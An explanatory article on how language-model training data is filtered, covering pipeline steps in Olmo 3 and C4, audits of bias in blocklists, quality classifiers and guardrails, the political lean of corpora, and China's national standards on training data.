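# Worldview-driven filtering of AI training data

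## How training text is filtered, and what makes a filter worldview-driven

Worldview-driven filtering means leaving text out of a language model's training data because its content conflicts with a religious, political or ideological position. Some model builders and governments do this with text they judge false, immoral or politically unacceptable. Researchers also filter out text on one subject, but they do it to measure what a model loses without it. Modern models generally learn from heavily filtered text, and most of that filtering has little to do with anyone's beliefs.

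Filtering matters most at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training program feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, arithmetic and many facts, all from the corpus, the collection of text it trains on. The result is a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

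### One web page through the pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its whole procedure, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step and reports how much most of the steps remove. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a competing pipeline, calls the core design of existing web pipelines largely homogeneous, so the Olmo 3 pipeline is a fair guide to others.

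Suppose a small creationist website has a page arguing, in 900 words of decent English, that a single flood carved the Grand Canyon. The page enters the Olmo 3 pipeline as one of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The first filter is a blocklist, which drops documents that contain listed words or come from listed sites. This one checks only web addresses, targets spam and pornography, and removes 0.9% of the pool. The creationist page passes. Rules about form then remove far more, discarding documents that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves, or are not in English. The length rules alone remove about 40% of the pool. After all these rules, 38.7 billion documents remain, including the creationist page.

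The pipeline then removes duplicates. Exact copies make up 67% of the remaining documents, and near-copies make up 23% of what is left after the exact copies are removed. If forty sympathetic sites reprinted the flood article with different headers, the pipeline keeps only the most recently crawled version. A final pass cuts repeated boilerplate out of individual pages, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

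Two classifiers now label the page. The first assigns it one of 24 topics, which could plausibly be "Religion" or "Science, Math and Technology". The second is a quality classifier, which scores documents by their similarity to examples its makers consider good. For Olmo 3, the good examples are instruction-and-answer collections, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and the contrasting examples are ordinary web text. The score therefore measures something like resemblance to a helpful explanation, and a patient, well-organised creationist page might score higher than a terse geological survey.

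The pipeline ranks documents by quality within each topic and drops the bottom 40%, so it might drop a page labeled as science but keep the same page if it were labeled as religion. Documents near the top of the ranking can enter the training mix up to seven times.

The last step is to set the mixing weights, which determine each topic's share of the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different topic proportions, tested them and fitted a regression to the scores. They then chose the proportions with the best predicted results, which strongly favoured science and software. Mixing weights also act as a filter, because they can reduce a topic to a very small share of the corpus without anyone banning it.

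About 3.15 billion web documents contribute text to the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those that entered the process. No step in the process tests whether a flood carved the canyon.

Many pipelines also use a toxicity classifier, though Ettinger and colleagues do not describe one for their web pages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes classifiers for nine languages, trained on text that annotators had marked for violence and abuse and for bias concerning race, gender and sexuality, religion or disability. The model's developers removed the 5% of documents that scored highest for toxicity in each language. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the same filters.

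Such classifiers are now often trained on the judgements of larger language models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese model, used a language model to grade 700,000 sampled documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to imitate the grades across the whole corpus. The filter can pick up whatever leanings the grading model has.

### Defining a filter by its reason

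A worldview-driven filter is a rule or classifier that removes text because its content conflicts with a religious, political or ideological position. The definition depends on the reason for removal, since the mechanism is the same in every case. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes blocking all of Wikipedia with the same kind of address list used against pornography. The block was meant to let others later combine the corpus with curated sources without overlap. A government could use an identical line of code to block Wikipedia because of its article on a massacre, and that filter would be worldview-driven.

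Defining these filters by their effects instead would include nearly every filter. An English-only rule removes more viewpoints than most censorship does. Legal filtering can also shift the balance. The Apertus project deletes pages whose owners have since opted out of AI crawling, even where the original crawl was permitted, which removes about 8% of the English tokens. If the sites that opt out lean one way politically, their removal will unintentionally tilt the corpus the other way.

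A workable test for a worldview-driven filter is whether its builder would keep a removed page if the page's conclusion were reversed and its accuracy, style and legal status stayed the same. Outsiders seldom have enough information to run this test, and three current pipelines show where they can't complete it.

Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, built a small German model at the Fraunhofer Institute and screened web addresses with a blocklist kept by Université Toulouse Capitole. They name fake news among its categories, alongside adult sites, malware and phishing. A mirror of the list, *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), shows 1,085 entries under "fakenews" and 145 under "sect", French for "cult", which is described only as "Sect". The RefinedWeb developers used the same list but chose categories such as adult content, phishing, gambling and hate, and left out "fakenews"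 and "sect". Removing fabricated news is a reasonable quality measure, since a model trained to predict fabrications will learn some. But the category descriptions give no criteria, so a reader cannot tell whether a site was listed for inventing stories or for its opinions.

The Apertus toxicity filter's makers present it as a compliance measure, and much of what it catches is presumably plain abuse. But they labeled an example in the classifier's training data as toxic if it scored above zero on any of five dimensions, including bias about religion and bias about gender and sexuality. A sermon against same-sex marriage might score above zero on one of these, and so might an atheist polemic. Testing whether the classifier treats the two alike would settle much of the dispute.

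JD.com, the Chinese retailer, discloses less detail. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a classifier that removes "policy-prohibited data" in line with "safety and ethical guidelines", but does not specify the policy. The company also scores documents for "factual accuracy" as part of assessing their quality. Worldview has no bearing on the accuracy of a page about the boiling point of water, but the two may be impossible to separate when the page is about the status of Taiwan.

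### What a classifier misses, and what it takes along

Whatever its purpose, a filter misses some target documents and wrongly flags some others. Recall is the share of target documents that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other documents that it flags.

If a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 20,000 targets (2%), a classifier that catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 3% of the other documents will remove 19,000 targets and 29,400 non-targets. About 61% of the removed documents will be non-targets, even though both error rates seem small, because non-targets outnumber targets 49 to 1 in the corpus. The classifier will also miss 1,000 targets. At the same rates, it would miss more than three million targets in a corpus of 3.15 billion documents.

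The builder can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score at which the filter removes a document. Suppose a stricter setting raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 10%. Only 200 targets would remain, but the filter would now remove 98,000 other documents, 68,600 more than before, to catch 800 more targets. In practice, builders often set the threshold by the share of text they want to keep. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the predecessor of Olmo 3, reports a quality cut-off of 0.03311014, which kept about 65.6% of the web text. The Apertus rule similarly removes 5% from each language, regardless of how vicious or polite that language's web pages are.

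Real classifiers can do worse than the invented one. On a held-out sample, the Olmo 3 topic classifier found 78.5% of the religious documents and 57.5% of the adult ones. Such errors are tolerable when sorting text into topics, which is the classifier's purpose. But anyone who used it to remove religion from a corpus would miss more than a fifth of the religious documents.

False positives also tend to occur in text that shares vocabulary with the filter's target. The RefinedWeb developers filtered adult material by web address alone because earlier work had found that word lists applied to page content also removed legal and medical text, while learned classifiers removed too much writing from minorities. Gold and colleagues reduce the problem by removing a page only if more than 0.5% of its words are profane, whereas a single listed word could get a page removed from the older C4 corpus.

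Lists of blocked web addresses also contain errors. The RefinedWeb developers' list matched 0.73% of 832 million pages. When the developers checked the most frequent matches by hand, they found wrongly listed blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. There were fewer than a hundred of these domains, but they had enough pages to make up a significant portion of what the list removed.

### Four ways to build a "curated" model

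The phrase "trained on approved sources" can describe four quite different products, which differ in what ends up in the weights.

Pretraining from scratch on a filtered corpus is the only method that keeps the unwanted text out of training entirely. The result is excluded knowledge, which the model lacks because the text carrying it was left out of training. This method is expensive, mainly because it requires training a new model. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and the rule-based filtering of the web data at about $11,300. A builder who admits only approved sources may also run short of text. For one large image-and-text collection, *Apertus 1.5* estimates that admitting only domains on a known list would discard about 96% of the material, while removing known refusals would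 discard about 2%. That list concerned consent rather than belief, but a doctrinal list would have the same problem.

Even when a model is trained from scratch, excluding documents is easier than excluding knowledge. Facts survive in documents the classifier missed, and in rebuttals, reviews and passing mentions. The RefinedWeb developers' own model, which was not trained on Wikipedia itself, predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as a same-sized model trained on a collection that included it (0.66 against 0.64 bits per byte, where lower is better). This measures text prediction rather than recall of particular facts, but it suggests that the rest of the web repeats much of what an encyclopedia contains. A model that writes training text for another may also reintroduce things the filter was meant to keep out. Gold and colleagues had an existing model rewrite web pages into 73 billion tokens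 of cleaner prose, and JD.com raised the synthetic share above 60% in a later stage of training.

Continued pretraining takes someone else's base model and gives it further next-word training on a new corpus. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. A later stage of Olmo 3's training, which works the same way, took about a day and a half, compared with about 45 days for the first stage. The new text shifts the model's vocabulary, emphasis and default assumptions. The model keeps what it learned from the original corpus, except for what the new training overwrites, and the builder doesn't choose what gets overwritten.

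In post-training, builders shape how a model answers, including what it refuses. They train it on example answers and on pairs of better and worse replies, and reward it for good ones. If they use this stage to stop the model from discussing a subject, the result is suppressed knowledge, which the model has but was trained not to state. A user cannot tell from a single refusal whether knowledge was suppressed or excluded, meaning the model never learned it. Rephrasing the question or training the model a little further can bring back a suppressed answer, but rephrasing cannot recover excluded knowledge.

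Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, the system fetches passages from a chosen library and adds them to the model's input. The library's owner can choose texts as orthodox as they like, but the model is usually a general one, so when the library has nothing on a question, the answer comes from pretraining on the ordinary web.

Builders can combine these methods, and public descriptions often don't distinguish between them. The choice of method determines whether a religious model, such as the Catholic Ephrem, never learned about a heresy, declines to discuss it, or has better books to consult.

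### Calibration and the Brier score

A model that has lost knowledge will answer some questions less accurately, and its confidence may or may not fall as well. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a set of answers, about 70% of them are correct.

The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that is 90% confident every time and right 60% of the time scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each wrong one, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it had stated 60% every time, its score would have been 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

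When the model states the same confidence *p* every time and is right a fraction *q* of the time, the score splits into two parts:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part, 0.09, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, 0.24, would remain even if the stated confidence were exactly right. A model that assigned 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this model would do only slightly better than that even with perfect calibration.

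A filter can therefore do two separate kinds of damage. It can lower *q*, the share of questions the model gets right, and it can leave *p* unchanged, so that the model's confidence stays the same on questions it can no longer answer correctly. To attribute either effect to the filter, an experimenter needs a matched model, trained in the same way except for the filter.

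## The C4 blocklist and quality classifiers: exclusion without a stated worldview

Some filters remove certain groups' writing far more than others', even though their builders weren't defending a position. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train a model called T5. They kept only lines that ended in punctuation and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, so a court ruling or health leaflet that used a listed word once would be removed entirely.

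The list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations, according to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. The compilers admit that the choice of words is subjective, and give their criterion as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This criterion is sensible for a search box, where a wrongly listed word removes one suggestion, but in a training pipeline the same mistake removes every page that uses the word.

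### What the word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 both with and without the word list applied, and compared the two. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or about 21%. Removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A rule that removes a page for a single listed word tends to do this, because longer pages have more chances to contain one.

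"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" sorted 100,000 of the pages removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms the study tracked, those for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with removal, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. In a small sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. The rest of the sample was the kind of text the C4 team wanted to remove.

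In the most quoted result, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialect, trained on 60 million tweets, to estimate that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. The model labeled 97.8% of pages in the finished corpus White-aligned and 0.07% African American.

The size of the 2021 dialect finding is in doubt, though its direction holds up. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to read C4 pages that the same dialect model had labeled as theirs. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages where the model gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those where it gave 90% or more. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such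 as Lil Wayne, so some of the 42% is probably not dialect. But Deas and colleagues also ran a separate detector for 17 grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be driving", and every feature was rarer in the version of C4 with the word list applied.

The C4 blocklist was not a worldview-driven filter, because it removed pages for the words they contained, whatever position they argued. The list includes "sex," so it could remove both a page defending same-sex marriage and a page condemning it, and the corpus lost arguments about the subject from both sides.

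### What pipelines do now

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web text, and the open pipelines described earlier have mostly replaced C4's rule with address lists, profanity thresholds or trained toxicity classifiers. Address lists can also be borrowed from other uses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the Toulouse list, which several pipelines use, as a tool for controlling internet access in schools. The paper uses the list's adult section, which has about 3.7 million records.

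It is harder to tell how the closed labs filter their data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, published up to about the end of 2024, for methods of removing harmful text before training. They found no such methods mentioned in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2, and noted that recent reports tend to describe filtering more vaguely than those from a few years earlier.

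They also measured what share of the mentions of named people each filter deleted from samples of Common Crawl. The C4 word list deleted between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, depending on the group. A quality classifier that used Wikipedia as its model of good text deleted 11–17%. A second quality classifier, which used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, deleted 33–45%. The word list deleted mentions of women at the highest rate, while both quality classifiers deleted mentions of men at the highest rate. The quality classifiers are probably the best place to start looking for unintended exclusion today, because they remove much more.

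### How a quality classifier takes on its makers' taste

The makers of a quality classifier define quality only through the examples they choose. Any trait that distinguishes those examples from ordinary web text then counts as quality, including traits the makers never considered.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They used equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as positive examples. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights in a document, and converts the total into a probability that the document belongs with the positive examples. The rebuilt filter classified new text correctly about 92% of the time.

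They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which make a good test because the genre stays roughly constant while the writers' circumstances vary. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

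Newspapers from larger schools and from urban, educated and wealthy areas also scored higher. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. A doubling of local home values was associated with a gain of one point, as was an extra 17 percentage points of adults with degrees. Newspapers in a wholly rural county scored about 7 points below those in a wholly urban one. Together these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties scored higher too, but that correlation doesn't control for other factors and may only reflect that cities vote Democratic.

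To test whether the quality score tracks accuracy, Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two groups. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

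*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found similar patterns on a larger scale, using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to see whose sites ten common filters remove. Several quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic. Rules about form also affected some groups more than others. One widely used set, covering length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion, 19% from sites about law, and only 16% from sites of people who described themselves as atheists, one of the lowest rates for any role. Atheists' sites presumably contain a lot of continuous prose and few product listings, which would explain the low rate without any rule written to favour them.

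Filtering methods have changed since GPT-3, and one popular approach now keeps pages that look educational. FineWeb-Edu, which was built this way, had the smallest share of African American Language among the corpora Deas and colleagues examined, at 0.0009% of documents. The share in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, was about 200 times as large. Both numbers come from the unreliable dialect model, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be all error.

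### An audit of filters and guardrails

The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails. A guardrail is a separate model that screens a chatbot's prompts and answers during use, so it affects what users see but not what the chatbot learned.

The team drew sentences from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, identified mentions of gender and region, and recorded how often each system flagged them. The figures below are percentages of sentences flagged.

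| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase | slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C4 word list | sexual-word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma | toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | abuse classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | guardrail | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | guardrail | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
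| Qwen3Guard | guardrail | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, transgender people in particular. Its figures support this for the three guardrails and for one filter, the old C4 word list. The other three filters flagged transgender mentions as often as cisgender ones, or slightly less often.

The absolute rates also aren't safe to quote as removal rates, although the comparison between groups may still hold. According to the paper's method section, the rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so 76.8% does not mean that the C4 list would delete three quarters of all sentences mentioning transgender people. The published numbers don't quite fit that description either, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. If every sentence had been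 flagged, they would add up to at least 100%.

The audit also does not separate the effect of a group's name from the effect of the content that appears with it online. If web pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic, an unbiased pornography filter would flag them more often. The regional results suggest a similar effect. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates that close to 100% seem more likely to come from a batch of similar pages than from how the filters treat the region in general.

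Stranisci and colleagues then asked two undergraduate linguistics students to judge the flagged text. The students read 500 sentences, decided whether they would remove each one, and could describe the harms of keeping it and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence describing how to examine a wart, and the students kept it.

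That disagreement is striking, but the evidence for it is narrow. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but both answered "keep" so often that they would have agreed on about 72% of sentences by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, which is moderate. The team also over-sampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are presumably the borderline ones. People might well remove a larger share of a random sample of flagged text, which would contain plenty of plain pornography.

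The audit was not looking for political content, but all three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing Democrats of using asylum to bring in future voters, which no filter had flagged. One annotator objected that removing it would mean "loss of some political points of view". Among sentences that had passed every filter, 22.8% of the "unsafe" verdicts from Qwen3Guard, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, fell under "Politically Sensitive". Using such a guardrail to clean training data would filter the corpus on political grounds.

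### The political balance of training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political lean of the corpora behind three open model families. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each corpus, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document left, right or neutral. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, they used the left or right label. These figures are from a 2026 revision that covers Olmo 3.

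| Corpus | Stage | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs (Olmo 3) | post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

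About 95% of pretraining documents took no side, and among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere. The labels are imperfect, but the true imbalance may be larger, because on a test set of American news articles the two labeling models found 75% of the right-leaning pieces and only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A second check, by news outlet, found that 80–86% of matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning.

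"Left" here also has a specific American meaning. The instructions to the labeling models listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as right-leaning, and counted support for regulation or social programs as left. By that standard, a dry report recommending emissions limits could count as left-leaning.

Ceron and colleagues suggest that curation has only a limited effect on the political make-up of a corpus. Every corpus does skew left, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranges from 1.66 to 2.55 among the pretraining corpora. The study's figures imply a ratio of about 2.75 for the older Olmo 2 corpus, against 1.77 for its successor. If the labels are comparable, the developer removed a good part of the imbalance when it revised its pipeline, apparently without intending to.

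To connect the data with the models, they scored both on eight policy issues. A corpus's score on an issue is the number of documents in favour minus the number against, divided by their total. RefinedWeb had 839 documents supporting stronger environmental protection and 217 opposing it, so its score was (839 − 217) / 1,056 = 0.59. On restricting migration, it had 234 for and 280 against, a score of −0.09. They scored the models using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each with varied wording.

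The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was already 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining corpus, before any post-training. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

These correlations are weaker evidence about causes than they appear, and the paper acknowledges that it shows only association. Each correlation is based on eight data points. More importantly, the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Showing that the data produced the stance would require changing the political balance of a corpus and training matched models on each version.

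### Is an ordinary corpus neutral?

Gururangan and colleagues argue that there is no truly general-purpose corpus, because whoever builds one has to decide whose writing counts as good. The evidence supports them. An unfiltered corpus would not be neutral either, because the crawl itself is lopsided. Dodge and colleagues found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of C4 pages. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many pages as those in the United States, and servers in Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to authorship, since a Nigerian business may rent server space in Virginia, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

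Even respectable sources differ in how positively they describe different groups. In C4 as a whole, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in *Al Jazeera* articles. A dataset builder who treated either outlet as the standard of good journalism would also be choosing how positively the data describes these groups relative to each other.

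It is also unclear what would make a corpus neutral. It could give left and right equal space, follow public opinion in one country or worldwide, or follow expert opinion, and each choice would produce a very different collection. An equal split on whether vaccines cause autism would misrepresent the evidence. Ceron and colleagues ask builders only to document what is in the data, not to balance it.

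So an ordinary corpus is not neutral. A developer with a particular worldview could use this to justify filtering, arguing that every corpus leans somewhere, that many religious users already complain of a secular lean, and that one more slant does no special harm. The usual reply is that deliberate exclusion differs morally from unintended skew, and there are decent reasons to accept it.

People who exclude material by accident respond differently to criticism than people who do it on purpose. The C4 team wanted less pornography and abuse in the data. Losing pages on marriage law was a mistake by their own standards, so pointing it out gave them and their successors a reason to change the rule. Someone who removes a doctrine on purpose will take a report that it is missing as proof that the filter works.

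The other difference is how much of the disfavoured view remains. Unintended skew usually leaves plenty. If the rate for Dolma 3 held across the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix, about 68 million of them would lean right. A model can learn a position very well from 68 million documents, even if the opposite position appears more often. A deliberate filter is meant to remove all of the disfavoured view, and a thorough one also removes the rebuttals and summaries from which a model might have inferred it.

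People whose writing is filtered out lose the same thing whatever the motive, and the defense that the exclusion was unintended weakens once its effects are known. Before 2021, someone using the C4 word list could honestly have said they didn't know it removed medical and legal pages. A dataset builder who applied it today would be accepting a known loss, which is closer to a deliberate choice than to an accident.

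## China's rules on training data

China is the clearest case of deliberate exclusion from training data. Its government has published a list of content that developers must keep out, and criticism of the political system can fall under several entries. It has also published the tests a corpus must pass.

### From a regulation to two standards

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's internet, and six other state bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official values that include patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The article also forbids inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The *Interim Measures* exempt companies and research institutes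 that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public.

Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation, both in force since 1 November 2025, turn this general rule into a procedure engineers can use to decide which web pages to delete. The broader one, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025, the "safety standard" below), covers training data, the finished model and the service around it. The other, *生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025; GB/T 45652-2025, the "data standard"), is a security specification for pretraining and fine-tuning data.

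TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity, oversaw both standards. The safety standard grew out of the committee's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Many of the drafters work for the companies that have to comply. The safety standard lists 41 drafting organisations, headed by a state electronics institute and the national computer emergency response team. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security took part, as did Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

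The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. A company launching a public chatbot would still find the safety standard hard to ignore, because it targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their filing and registration with regulators. Companies can run the tests themselves or use an outside assessor, and regulators can use the same methods as a reference. JD.com removes "policy-prohibited data" without naming the policy, which may well be these standards.

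### The 31 risks

An appendix to the safety standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The 29 risks in the first four groups make up "illegal and unhealthy information", which developers must filter out.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
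| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | invading privacy, defamation, using someone's likeness |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | grossly inaccurate medical information |

Most of this would be familiar to a compliance officer in Europe. Even the first group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which developers elsewhere also filter. Its distinctly political entries are inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. Two other entries, "false and harmful information" and anything else that the law prohibits, could also cover political content.

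The political entries pass the test for a worldview-driven filter. A developer might have to remove an accurate article that blames the national leadership for a botched flood rescue, because it harms the national image, but could keep an equally accurate article that praises the leadership for the parts of the rescue that worked. A copyright rule would treat the two alike. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of an earlier draft of the data standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

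### From a source to a finished corpus

Suppose a company wants to train on a Chinese-language news site. Under the safety standard, it must first sample the site and estimate how much of the content is illegal or unhealthy. If the share exceeds 5%, the company may not collect from the site. Otherwise, it collects the articles and samples them again, and if the share exceeds 5% this time, it may not train on anything from the site.

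The 5% rule can exclude a great deal of permitted text because it applies to whole sites. If 6% of a site's articles are forbidden, the company can't use the other 94% either. The C4 word list had a similar effect on individual pages, removing a whole page because of one word.

The rule's strictness depends on what counts as a source, which under the standard can be a domain name, a data provider or an open dataset. A site that would fail on its own could therefore enter as part of a large public dataset whose average is below 5%, and the company would have to filter out the forbidden articles one by one.

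Neither standard sets a sample size for these source checks. If the company read only 50 articles from a site where 8% were forbidden, it would have about a 23% chance of finding two or fewer and so passing the site. With 1,000 articles, the chance would be well under 0.1%. An assessor later examines at least 10% of the company's assessment records and could find a missing check this way, but not necessarily a weak one.

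Next, the company must filter all the data it has collected, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it at least once a week. Each of the eight risks in the first group needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company has wide discretion over the rest. For text, the data standard also calls for separate keyword lists and classifiers in each language, and for a library of ambiguous terms, presumably to handle words with both innocent and forbidden uses.

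A company that uses foreign data must also combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which neither standard defines. "Foreign" here means from outside the mainland, so it includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Like the mixing weights in an ordinary pipeline, this requirement can reduce a viewpoint's share of the data without banning it.

The data standard requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and it counts all text in one language as one type. This seems unworkable if taken literally. If every website were a separate source, a company could use at most 100 websites for all its Chinese text, so developers presumably treat whole datasets or kinds of supplier as sources.

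The safety standard requires two final checks of the corpus before training. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. Both checks apply separately to text, images, audio and video.

The safety standard also tests the finished model. At least 90% of its answers to a sample of 1,000 risky questions must be clean. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those on a second list. The second list has to include questions about China's system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoided talking about China would fail.

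These tests of answers mostly concern post-training. A company could pass them with a model that was trained on forbidden material and then trained not to repeat it. Studies of chatbot answers, such as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, therefore cannot by themselves show what a developer left out of the training data.

### What the final checks can catch

In the human check, a corpus passes if the sample of 4,000 contains no more than 160 bad items. If 5% of the corpus is bad, a sample will contain 200 bad items on average, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 13.8. The limit of 160 is almost three standard deviations below that average, and the chance of passing is about 0.2%. The chance rises steeply as the bad share falls:

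| Bad share of corpus | Average bad items in sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

A company that gathered only sources just below the 5% limit and did no further filtering would almost certainly fail the human check. But a filter that removed only about 31% of the bad items would bring their share down from 5% to 3.5%, and the corpus would then pass 96% of the time.

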